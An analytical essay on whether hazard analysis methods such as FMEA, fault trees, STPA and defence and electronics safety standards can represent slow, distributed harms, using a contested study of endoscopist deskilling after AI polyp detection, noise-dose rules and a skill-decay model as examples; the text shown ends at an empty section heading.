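# Can hazard analysis represent chronic and distributed losses? FMEA, fault trees, STPA and AI safety cases

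## Hazard analysis and losses that build up slowly

Hazard analysis is the systematic search, before or during use, for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers developed its main methods for machinery such as aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, where harm usually comes from a sudden accident, such as a crash or an explosion, that injures people or destroys equipment. These methods may not be able to describe harms that build up over months or years, or that are spread thinly across many people, while every part of the system works as its designers intended. A recent study of cancer screening technology in Poland shows this difficulty on a small scale.

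### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. Several companies now sell AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used the tools and 36.7% when they did not.

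*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly use such a tool perform without it. Four Polish centres had installed one at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers used past records to compare unassisted examinations from about three months before installation with unassisted examinations from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool was installed and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval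 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

On days when the tool was on, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing only the "on" and "off" days after installation would therefore credit the AI with a gain of about three points, while comparing both groups with autumn 2021 would show a decline in each. Neither the gain nor the decline on "on" days is statistically firm, but the choice of baseline, the state of affairs without the system, determines whether the tool appears to help or harm. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit in the randomised trials came from control groups whose unassisted performance had already slipped. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used the tools before.

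The study has weaknesses. It is observational, and the two groups of patients differed. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity at the centres, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the extra workload could by itself have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of practice could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had changed their habits instead. Zhou notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, which strongly affects what the doctor finds. Detection fell most at the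 centres with the highest starting rates, which Budzyń and colleagues concede could be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) read the same numbers more charitably in a letter, calling the change "skill reallocation". In their view, a doctor who can rely on a tool to spot polyps practises spotting less and attends to other parts of the examination, which becomes unsafe only when institutions let the unaided skill lapse. Three of the study's authors replied in the same issue that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needed proper trials to find out whether the effect is real.

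Later work has not reproduced the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the tool and 27.2% after its removal (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly different from the initial share.

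The Polish doctors, however, were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the two studies do not test quite the same thing. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may exist while doctors use AI and fade after they stop. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, report a Japanese study closer to the Polish arrangement. They put AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms, compared 4,712 matched patients over three years, and found no decline in the rooms without it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and such improvement could hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group concedes that the studies of deskilling differ too much in period, population and method to settle the matter. Sánchez (2026), in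 *Augmentation or erosion?*, likewise concludes that the wider literature on doctors and AI does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

The decline is possible but unproven, and the evidence since 2025 has mostly gone against a large, lasting one. This uncertainty matters less for hazard analysis than for medicine, because the analyst's job is to work out what could go wrong, usually before anyone has data. At their old rate, the Polish doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. If the tool caused that drop, roughly 39 people went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have caught a few months earlier. No record identifies those people, and nobody had an incident to report, because the software marked polyps as specified.

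### What the three methods look for

In hazard analysis, an analyst starts with something people want to protect, works out how the system might damage it, and identifies actions that designers and operators can take, such as adding a barrier or changing a procedure. The methods differ mainly in where the analyst looks for sources of damage.

In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst makes a table of the ways each part of a system can fail and the effects of each failure. For a colonoscopy room, the table would have rows for a frozen image and for a detection tool that stops marking polyps. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for a rival method, say FMEA is based on the assumption that component failures cause accidents. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for its safety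 assessments until the Challenger accident in 1986.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one unwanted event and traces it back, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. For colonoscopy, the unwanted event might be "the doctor perforates the bowel". NIST, the US standards agency, classes fault tree analysis as top-down and deductive in its glossary. If the analyst can assign a probability to each smaller event, the tree yields a probability for the unwanted one. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 became the leading technical guide.

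System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, looks for inadequate control instead of failed parts. The analyst diagrams who or what controls what and what feedback each controller gets, then asks which control actions would be dangerous if missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, illustrates the idea with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. During a restart, a protection system closed the gas discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare. That also trapped the gas, the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could handle, and the reactor exploded, although the protection devices had all worked as designed. An STPA analyst in a colonoscopy clinic would ask, among other things, whether anyone there sees the doctors' unassisted detection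 rates.

STPA looks the best suited of the three to the Polish case, since it does not need anything to break. But harm that arises without any failure can still take the form of an event, as the explosion at Moerdijk did, so a method that can analyse such harm may still depend on there being an event.

### Slow causes and slow losses

Engineers are used to processes that take years, but this doesn't mean that their methods deal with slow harm, because a slow process can end in a sudden loss. Leveson and Thomas give a standard example. Moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, weakening the metal until, at a certain operating pressure, the tank ruptures and throws out fragments that injure people or damage equipment. Most of this chain may take years, but nobody is hurt until the rupture, and an inspector who finds the rust in time can prevent all of the harm. The accident at Moerdijk also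 had a slow cause. The reactor catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests that had once shown it would not react with the chemical used to warm it up.

In a slow loss, by contrast, each missed adenoma is already part of the harm, and there is no final step that an engineer could block to prevent the rest. Some missed adenomas may become cancers, and a cancer diagnosis is an event for the patient. But endoscopists have always missed some adenomas, so no single diagnosis can be traced to the tool, and the loss exists only as a difference between two rates.

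One rough test is to ask for the date the loss happened. An accident investigator can give one for a ruptured tank. For the Polish clinics, the best available answer is that the loss happened perhaps some time after the end of 2021.

The same process can be both a slow cause and a slow loss, which is one reason people confuse the two. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who also commented for the Science Media Centre, worried about what would happen if a cyber-attack suddenly took the AI away from doctors who had come to depend on it. As with the corroded tank, skill wears away unnoticed until an outage exposes the loss. An analyst could easily record that scenario using any of the three methods. The analyst could then easily believe that deskilling was covered, even though the analysis still contained nothing about an ordinary day when the tool is scheduled to be off and the doctor finds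 slightly less than before.

How widely a loss is spread across people is separate from how fast it arrives. A distributed loss falls on many people or institutions, each of whom may bear little of it, and it can be sudden. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when the car ferries of coastal Washington state came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, which blocked the decks until enough tow trucks arrived. Many travellers each lost some time, and everyone could see it happening. The table gives one example for each combination of speed and spread.

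| | Concentrated (a few bear most of it) | Distributed (many bear a little each) |
|---|---|---|
| **Acute** (a moment produces it) | The reactor explosion at Moerdijk, which struck two people working nearby | The disabled rental cars that halted the Washington ferries |
| **Chronic** (it builds up, with no single event) | A machine operator's gradual loss of hearing from years beside a loud press | Fewer adenomas found across the patients of four clinics, if the Polish result holds |

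The lower right cell is the hardest because it lacks the two things that usually bring a harm to an analyst's attention: an event that starts an investigation, and someone who has suffered enough to complain and knows it. Many of the gradual effects that people fear from AI systems would belong there.

Losses that build up slowly are awkward for hazard analysis, but it is less clear why they tend to be missing from it. The reason may be the definitions. If a standard counts only unplanned events as accidents, an analyst who follows it has no reason to record a slow loss. It may be the diagrams, if their boxes and gates accept only things that happen at a particular time. It may be the scoring, since ratings of a failure's severity and frequency have no obvious value for a harm that is continuous and tiny for each person. Or the methods may be adequate in principle, but the measurements may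 be missing.

The colonoscopy case gives some support to the last of these. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a decline only because the clinics already recorded what each examination found and a trial happened to keep the AI switched off on some days. A clinic that used the tool every day would have had no unassisted detection rate to track. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as two separate indicators, and to schedule regular practice without it. Even then, the detection rate is only a proxy for the outcomes patients care about. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancers or deaths, so its effect on these final losses, whether an increase or a decrease, is still unmeasured.

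The four explanations require very different fixes. An analyst can quickly widen a definition but may be unable to recover a missing baseline once everyone uses the system. Anyone who has to argue that an AI system's gradual effects on society are acceptable needs to know which explanation applies.

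## What counts as an accident, a loss and a hazard

To record the missed adenomas in the Polish clinics, an analyst must first find a term for them in the method. Depending on the text, the term might be accident, mishap, loss, harm or failure, and some of these apply only to things that happen at a particular time.

Several of the definitions compared here come from a 1995 book by Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook. Ladkin (1998), who researches the causes of accidents, quotes them and tests them on an example. He later wrote a glossary, *Definitions and Terminology*. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines the terms used in safety work on American defence systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), or IEC 61508-4,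 defines the terms used for electronics that perform safety functions.

| Text | Term | Key wording | Does it need an event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson (1995), quoted by Ladkin | Accident | "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected) event" that causes a specified level of loss | Yes |
| Leveson (1995), quoted by Ladkin | Hazard | A state that, in some surroundings, will "lead inevitably to an accident (loss event)" | Yes, through "accident" |
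| Leveson and Thomas | Loss | "involves something of value to stakeholders" | No |
| Leveson and Thomas | Hazard | "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings | No |
| Department of Defense | Mishap | "event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness" or damage | Yes |
| Department of Defense | Hazard | A condition that could lead to "an unplanned event or series of events (i.e. mishap)" | Yes, an unplanned one |
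| IEC | Harm | "physical injury or damage to the health of people" | No |
| IEC | Hazard | "potential source of harm" | No |
| *Definitions and Terminology* | Accident | "An event whose causal consequences include harm" | Yes |
| *Definitions and Terminology* | Failure | A phenomenon in which a system "does not perform its required or expected function" | No, but something must underperform |

Wherever the table has a plain "yes", the requirement for an event comes from the definition of "accident" or "mishap". None of these texts defines "harm" or "loss" as requiring an event. A hazard is defined by what it can lead to, so it requires an event if that outcome is an accident but not if it is a loss.

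### How "accident" became "loss" in STPA

In 1995, Leveson defined a hazard as something that leads to an "accident (loss event)". The 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas says "loss" instead, dropping the word "event". They say they chose a single term to avoid confusion, because different industries speak of preventing accidents, mishaps or adverse events. They do not mention slow losses at this point, so the new definition seems to make room for them only as a by-product of simpler vocabulary.

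The definition still leaves room for slow losses. Its examples include pollution and the loss of reputation or customer satisfaction, all of which can happen gradually, with no identifiable date. But none of the examples explicitly describes a slow loss, and a newcomer who reads "loss of life or injury to people" will probably think of a crash.

The older definition also requires an accident to cause at least "a specified level of loss". Whether a distributed loss meets that threshold can depend on whether the analyst applies it to each person or to everyone together. If the detection tool caused the Polish decline, a threshold could easily exclude the six-point rise in each patient's chance of a missed adenoma but include the roughly 39 extra misses among all of them. *Definitions and Terminology* calls the expected harm to one person individual risk and the expected harm without that restriction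 societal risk. The definitions therefore allow for distributed losses, but such a loss can look negligible if an analyst reports only individual risk.

Ladkin found a different problem, in the word "inevitably". He imagined a world of three objects, each of which has property 1, 2 or 3 and can only move upwards, one step at a time. Two objects, x and y, form the system, and z is its environment. The system starts with x and y both at 1. The loss occurs if the world reaches the state where x is at 1, y at 2 and z at 3. Only one object changes at a time, and every possible change is equally likely.

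Suppose z has reached 3 while x and y are still at 1. If y moves next, the loss occurs. If x moves next, the loss can never occur, because x cannot go back. The two moves are equally likely, so the loss is not inevitable, and by Leveson's 1995 definition the system's starting state is not a hazard. Yet the loss can follow directly from it. Ladkin puts the overall chance of loss at about a third. His probabilities imply that about four in five of those losses happen without the system ever entering a hazard state.

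Slow losses tend not to follow inevitably from a hazard in any single case. A doctor who has become less skilled at spotting adenomas will not inevitably miss any particular one. Leveson and Thomas dropped "inevitably" from their definition of a hazard, although their phrase "will lead to a loss" still implies some of the same certainty. That phrase fits a group of patients better than an individual, because a less skilled doctor is almost certain to miss more adenomas over several hundred patients. *Definitions and Terminology* does not require certainty. It defines a hazard as a phenomenon that "substantially raises risk", and risk as the expected value of harm. A decline in skill could meet that definition even if no single miss were certain.

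### Planned events in MIL-STD-882E

Unusually, the military standard also counts "negative environmental impacts from planned events" as mishaps, in a sentence that follows the wording in the table. Residue from rocket firings that builds up in a test range's soil is therefore a mishap, even if every firing goes as planned.

In *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the new definitions, Rodriguez (2012) explains that the sentence let environmental specialists use the standard's method for assessing risk. The sentence also fits a distinction in the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000). In its foreword, the Department commits to protecting people from "accidental" death, injury or occupational illness, but doesn't use that word in its commitment to protect the quality of the environment. The 2012 edition also defines an environmental impact as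 an adverse change that the system causes "wholly or partially", which suits distributed harm because a system that contributes a small share of the pollution can still have an impact.

The definition of a hazard does not quite match that of a mishap, because it requires an "unplanned" event. According to Rodriguez, this word emphasises that mishaps are typically not planned. Taken literally, the definition makes the residue from the test range a mishap that no hazard leads to. An analyst can include the planned impacts by giving priority to the "i.e. mishap" in the same definition, but the wording does not settle whether that reading is correct. The Air Force uses the same definition of a hazard in one of its own instructions.

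It is also unclear whether the standard counts harm to people from planned events as a mishap. It names only environmental impacts from such events, which could be read as excluding harm to people. The main definition supports a broader reading, because "unintentional" describes the death or injury and not the event. On that reading, routine work that unintentionally makes people ill would qualify. The definition also lists occupational illness, much of which comes from long exposure, such as gradual hearing loss from working beside a press. The standard has a separate Health Hazard Analysis task, and it defines safety as freedom from "conditions that can cause" death, illness or damage, without mentioning an event.

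The more generous reading seems better for occupational illness, but the drafters evidently did not revise all their terms to cover slow harm. Definitions from NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, are awkward in the same way. An injury can come from "acute or chronic exposure", but a mishap is still "an occurrence in a sequence of events".

Either reading covers only death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. A cancer that develops from a missed adenoma might count as an injury, but the doctors' loss of skill by itself would not.

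### Long-term harm in IEC 61508

The IEC took its definition of a hazard, "potential source of harm", from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. A note under the definition includes dangers with "a long-term effect on a person's health", such as the release of a toxic substance. The note clearly covers delayed harm, but it is less clear whether it covers harm that builds up during normal operation, because a toxic release may be sudden even if the illness takes years.

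In the neighbouring definitions, a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which a person is exposed to a hazard, and a hazardous event is a "hazardous situation which results in harm". Neither definition limits how long the situation lasts. Although "event" suggests something brief, twenty years of work beside a loud press would be a hazardous event if it damaged the worker's hearing.

The IEC definition does restrict the kind of harm, covering only harm to people's bodies and health. Under a further note, analysts who want to widen the definition, for instance to include environmental damage with no effect on health, should do so when they define the scope of the work. Unless they widen it, the analysis excludes damage to skills, trust or income, even when that damage happens suddenly.

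In 2010 this edition was replaced by a second edition, which the Slovenian standards body, SIST, adopted as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2011). Anyone who relies on the note about long-term health should quote it from the edition that governs their project.

### Failure is a separate obstacle

FMEA depends on the word "failure", which excludes different cases than "accident" does. Ladkin quotes Leveson's 1995 definition of failure as the "nonperformance or inability of the system or component to perform its intended function". *Definitions and Terminology* defines a failure as a phenomenon, which can be a lasting state as well as an event, so a sensor that reads slightly low for ten years is in a state of failure throughout. "Failure" can therefore cover slow harm, but it excludes harm from systems or components that perform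 their intended function.

An FMEA would not list the detection tool in Poland as a failure, because the tool marked polyps as specified. An analyst could choose a larger item, such as the whole clinic, and define its function as finding adenomas. Whether the clinic failed would then depend on the detection rate that somebody had required beforehand. If the managers had required at least 25%, the later rate of 22.4% would be a failure, but if they had required 20%, the clinic would have performed its function throughout.

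Each fault tree must have one unwanted event at the top, so it can represent a slow loss only if someone can describe that loss as an event. Leveson and Thomas group fault trees with other methods that they describe as built on chains of events.

### Stretching "series of events"

*Definitions and Terminology* defines an event as a change of state, which the analyst specifies by giving the states before and after. The definition sets no limit on the time between them, so a slow decline seems to qualify. An example is the change from "the doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients" to "the doctors find adenomas in 22% of patients". The glossary also has a term for something longer, a process, which is a stretch of behaviour that the analyst treats as a unit, "as if it were an event with more states than two".

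The glossary requires a process to fit within a measurable, bounded interval. A tank's rupture has a natural start and end, but the analyst has to choose an end point for a loss that is still going on. In the Polish study the researchers chose the end point, and they might have found a larger loss, or none, over a longer interval.

A more serious difficulty is that the stretched reading excludes very little. Every examination is an event, and in some of them the doctor misses an adenoma. The examinations of early 2022 are therefore a series of events resulting in harm, but so are those of autumn 2021, before anyone had installed the tool. To separate them, the analyst needs a test of causation. Under the glossary's counterfactual test, A is a necessary causal factor of B if B would not have happened without A. Since nobody can trace a single missed adenoma to the tool, the test works only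 for the rate, which is not one of the events in the series.

Traffic is a more extreme example. According to the glossary, a person's chance of dying on German roads is roughly 1 in 15,000 per year. If any series of events that results in deaths can be one mishap, then a year of German traffic is one mishap, and so is a decade of it. The definition would no longer help investigators decide where to begin. The glossary reports a similar problem with a common definition of a hazard. Even a routine airline flight would meet that definition, because a strong enough storm could bring the aircraft down.

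Even the stretched reading misses some slow losses. An event is a change in a system's state, but a loss is relative to a baseline, which may itself be moving. For example, trainee doctors who use a detection tool might raise their unassisted detection rate from 20% to 25% over a year, while similar trainees without the tool reach 28%. The tool has left the first group three points below the rate they would otherwise have reached. But every change in their own record is an improvement, so no series of those changes amounts to a loss.

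The glossary's discussion of causes offers a partial solution. It calls the phrase "chain of events" misleading, because causes usually form a network and include states as well as events. Ladkin therefore allows lasting conditions among the causes of an accident. He still defines an accident as an event, but his definitions of harm and risk do not depend on it. An analyst can therefore start from harm, and use "accident" only for cases that have a date, without broadening any of the definitions.

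### Who decides that a loss counts

A slow loss has no event to start an investigation, so someone has to decide to count it as a loss. Ladkin, following Leveson, holds that people decide what counts as a loss and how much of it makes an accident, and that they cannot get the answers from systems science.

In STPA, the stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis begins. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders (users, producers, customers and operators, for example), asking what each group values, and turning each value into a loss. Any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder can be included. They also note that, in practice, management, customers or government regulations may define the losses. A hospital manager who has just bought a detection tool has little reason to propose "worn skills" as a loss. Patients would have a reason, but none of them can observe a six-point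 change in their own chances. A regulator or public health body is more likely to propose it, because it can see the total across patients.

The omission is hard to correct later, because every result of an STPA traces back to a loss on the list. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to document any losses they deliberately exclude. Reviewers can then challenge those exclusions, but the record won't include losses that nobody thought of.

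The Department of Defense requires an official to accept each known risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a "user representative" must formally agree. This is a military command or agency that represents the system's users or whatever is exposed to the risk. Medium and low risks need only the program manager's acceptance, according to Rodriguez. Members of the public who each bear a little of the harm have no representative of their own.

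The Department has nevertheless widened its list of harms. Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) describes an amendment that added a definition of civilian harm. The definition covers casualties and damaged property, and planners should also consider, as far as practicable, effects on the essential services and systems "on which civilian life depends". Losing such a service is almost inherently a distributed loss. The change came from an action plan that followed a decision by the Secretary of Defense in August 2022, and the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) put it into force thirteen months later. It applies to military operations during hostilities, and the changes Hales lists do not alter the definitions of mishap and hazard. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that reviewers had since identified 62 gaps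 in the standard, but that a new edition would need the approval of the Defense Standardization Council.

How freely an analyst can define a loss therefore depends largely on the standard or method in use. The definitions in MIL-STD-882E are mandatory for anyone who works under it, so an analyst on a defence contract cannot simply substitute the STPA handbook's "loss". Under IEC 61508, the analyst can widen "harm" if those who set the scope agree. With STPA, the analyst can add the missed adenomas to the list of losses if even one stakeholder objects to them.

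## Writing a chronic loss and its hazard

Once a stakeholder has objected to the missed adenomas, the analyst has to write down the loss. In STPA a few words are usually enough, and some of the losses that Leveson and Thomas list are as short as "loss of mission". Such a short description works for a crash because everyone can tell when one has happened, but the description of a chronic loss has to specify how to tell whether it has happened.

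### The wording of the loss

The description of a chronic loss should specify who bears it, what quantity declines, the baseline, the period, and how much decline is unacceptable. The STPA handbook does not require these details, but the US rule on workplace noise, 29 CFR 1910.95, provides all five for hearing. The rule appears as *Occupational noise exposure* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The table shows the five details for hearing and for the Polish clinics, where the period and the unacceptable decline are assumptions.

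| Detail | Hearing, under the noise rule | Adenomas, in the Polish clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Each employee whose noise exposure averages 85 decibels or more over eight hours | Patients whom doctors examine without the tool |
| What declines | Hearing at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz, in either ear | The share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma |
| Baseline | A hearing test within six months of first exposure at that level | The rate expected for similar patients if the clinics had never installed the tool |
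| Period | From the baseline test onwards, with a new test every year | Any 12 months (assumed) |
| Unacceptable amount | An average change of 10 decibels | More than three percentage points (assumed) |

A bad wording would be "deskilling caused by over-reliance on AI". It leaves out who is worse off and by how much, and it names a cause before the analysis has looked for one. Leveson and Thomas advise against putting specific causes, such as "human error", into a loss. A better wording is:

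> L-1: In any 12 months, doctors find adenomas in patients examined without the tool at a rate more than three percentage points below the rate expected if the clinics had never installed it.

The number makes the loss testable, and the analyst should write the total number of patients next to the percentage. At the Polish clinics' rate of 648 unassisted examinations in three months, three percentage points would equal about 78 patients a year. Someone also has to justify choosing three points rather than two or five.

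The baseline needs the most care. Hearing declines with age even without noise, so the noise rule lets employers correct for ageing before they decide whether a worker's hearing has shifted. The clinics would need a similar correction for trainees, who should be improving. The rule also lets a specialist replace the baseline with a later, worse test if the shift persists. Later tests then measure change only from that lower level. An analyst who set a new baseline after every software update could miss a long decline in the same way.

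The choice of period can also hide a loss. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm whose junior staff get less and less practice at the work AI cannot do. In the baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, then 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. An analyst who looked only five years ahead would record no loss. The firm's capacity for work that the AI doesn't cover shrinks much more, by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050, so the choice of quantity matters as much as the choice of period.

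### From the loss to a hazard

A loss may depend on things that nobody in the clinic controls, but a hazard in STPA has to be something that designers or operators can manage. Leveson and Thomas give three criteria:

- A hazard is a state or condition of the system, not a component-level cause or a state of the environment.
- It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
- It is a state to be prevented.

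"AI assistance in use" does not work as the hazard, because a hazard is a state to be prevented and a clinic that buys a detection tool needs it to be in use. It is a state of the system, and it could lead to L-1 in bad enough conditions, for example if doctors used the tool daily for years and then had to work without it. Leveson and Thomas likewise rule out "aircraft in flight", which can arguably lead to a loss, because aircraft are built to fly.

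Adding an adjective doesn't help much. "Unsafe use of AI" is circular, a mistake the handbook specifically warns against, and "excessive use of AI" is no better until someone specifies how much is excessive. The repair is to do exactly that, by defining the hazard as an accumulated quantity that has passed a limit:

> H-1: The endoscopy service operates with an accumulated loss of unassisted skill above 10% [L-1].

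This hazard follows the handbook's template of a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses. The 10% threshold is another assumption. If fully practised doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients, a tenth of that is 2.8 points, just short of the three-point loss. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the service must keep the accumulated loss of skill at or below 10%. A further constraint is that if the loss of skill exceeds 10%, the service must detect this and restore practice before the three-point loss occurs.

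The repair works only if the system can do its job below the limit. If the clinic's purpose required the tool to be on for every examination, normal operation might eventually exceed any reasonable limit, and H-1 would fail for the same reason as "AI assistance in use". The analyst would then have found a conflict between fulfilling the clinic's purpose and preventing the loss, and managers would have to give up some of the purpose or accept some of the loss.

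H-1 can also become indistinguishable from L-1 if the clinic judges skill by the detection rate alone. The hazard and the loss then show up in the same number at almost the same time, leaving little chance to act. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the accumulated quantity from exposure, which here is how much of their work doctors have done with the tool. Occupational health specialists have long worked this way.

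### Health hazards in the military standard

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E covers harm of this kind in Task 207, the Health Hazard Analysis. It defines a health hazard as a condition "inherent to the operation" of equipment, or to its maintenance, storage or disposal, that can harm personnel by exposing them to physiological stresses. The possible harms include chronic illness and reduced job performance, and they can occur without any equipment failure.

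The contractor describes how people come into contact with the harmful agent and estimates its intensity or quantity. The evaluation should consider the total effect of all the stressors on a person and, whenever possible, how they reinforce one another. For noise and vibration, the contractor also reports the total population exposed during the system's expected life. Analysts need that figure to represent a distributed loss, but Task 207 requires it only in a paragraph about protective equipment and has no equivalent requirement for chemicals or other hazards.

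The US Army separates this work from accident prevention. Verlo (2010), in *An Analysis of U.S. Army Health Hazard Assessments*, explains that the Army's programme covers harm from normal use and excludes mishaps and equipment failures. One of her examples is the M198 howitzer, whose blast caused chest pain and bloody sputum in its own crews. The Army controlled the injury by limiting how many rounds a crew could fire in a given time. The hazard could be defined as firing too many rounds in too short a time, but not as firing a round, because that was the gun's purpose.

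An analyst could borrow the form of Task 207, but the task as written would not cover the Polish clinics, even if they were military. A doctor's loss of skill counts as reduced job performance, but a detection tool puts no obvious physiological stress on the doctor, and the patients are not personnel. The task also binds a contractor only if the contract names it, and the contractor must still rate each hazard on the standard's ordinary severity and probability scales. Verlo adds that the Army's formal assessments end when equipment enters full-rate production, which is too early to detect most chronic illness.

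### The noise dose

The workplace noise rule turns exposure into a single number, the dose. OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation*, an appendix to the rule from the US workplace safety regulator, gives the formulas:

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ)

T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5)

D is the dose in percent. C is the number of hours a worker spends at sound level L, measured in dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing), and T is the number of hours permitted at that level. A worker may spend eight hours at 90 dBA, and every extra 5 dBA halves the permitted time.

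Suppose a worker spends four hours at 90 dBA, three hours at 95 dBA and the last hour of the shift somewhere quiet.

| Exposure | Hours spent (C) | Hours permitted (T) | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dBA | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 95 dBA | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Whole shift | 7 | | 125% |

Neither exposure exceeds its own limit, but together they exceed the 100% dose limit. The combined dose is equivalent to eight hours at about 91.6 dBA. The worker passes 100% after six hours, when the noise is no louder than it was an hour earlier. An investigator would find nothing unusual at that moment, but could calculate exactly when it occurred.

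The eCFR text also sets an action level at a dose of 50%, which this worker reaches in the first four hours. At or above that level, the employer must offer hearing tests and protectors. If a test shows the 10-decibel shift, the employer must tell the worker in writing within 21 days and must normally fit or improve the protectors.

The dose starts again from zero each working day, so it doesn't measure exposure over a career. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, recommends a stricter limit, an average of 85 dBA, in *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998). Even at that level, it estimates that 40 years of exposure gives workers an 8% excess risk of hearing loss. A steady 85 dBA is a dose of only 50% under the OSHA formula. Workers can therefore stay within the legal dose every day and still lose hearing, which only the yearly tests would reveal. A rule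 for skill would also need both a limit on exposure and a regular test of the people exposed.

### A skill equation for the clinic

To carry the method over to colonoscopy, the analyst needs something to play the part of the dose formula. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, propose an equation in which skill grows through unaided practice and fades when a worker hands tasks to AI. With separate rates for the two processes, and with skill measured as a fraction of its fully practised level, it becomes:

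dS/dt = r(1 − u)(1 − S) − f·u·S

S is the doctor's unassisted skill, and u is the share of examinations done with the tool on. r is the rate of relearning through practice, and f is the rate of forgetting. Caosun and Aral mostly set the two rates equal, which implies that someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half their potential skill. That seems too severe for experienced endoscopists, but the equation also allows unequal rates.

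The following numbers are all assumed. Let f be 0.02 per week and r be 0.06 per week, and let a doctor's detection rate be proportional to S, starting at 28%. If the tool is on for half of all examinations, S drifts down towards 0.75, or a detection rate of 21%. It falls below 0.9, the limit in H-1, after about 13 weeks. Setting dS/dt to zero gives the level at which skill settles for any amount of use:

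S* = r(1 − u) / (r(1 − u) + f·u)

To keep S at 0.9 or above indefinitely, the doctor can use the tool for at most a quarter of examinations.

Exposures combine here as they do with noise. Suppose a doctor works at two hospitals, and examinations done with the tool at each hospital make up a fifth of the doctor's total. The use at one hospital alone would leave S at 0.92, within the limit. The use at both raises u to 0.4, and S passes the limit after about 18 weeks and settles at 0.82. Neither hospital could discover this from its own records.

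The permitted share of assisted examinations depends heavily on the ratio of r to f. If doctors relearn only as fast as they forget, the share drops from 25% to 10%. If they relearn nine times as fast, it rises to 50%. The hazard can be written in the same form in each case, but a clinic manager would want to know which limit to use.

### Where the comparison with noise breaks down

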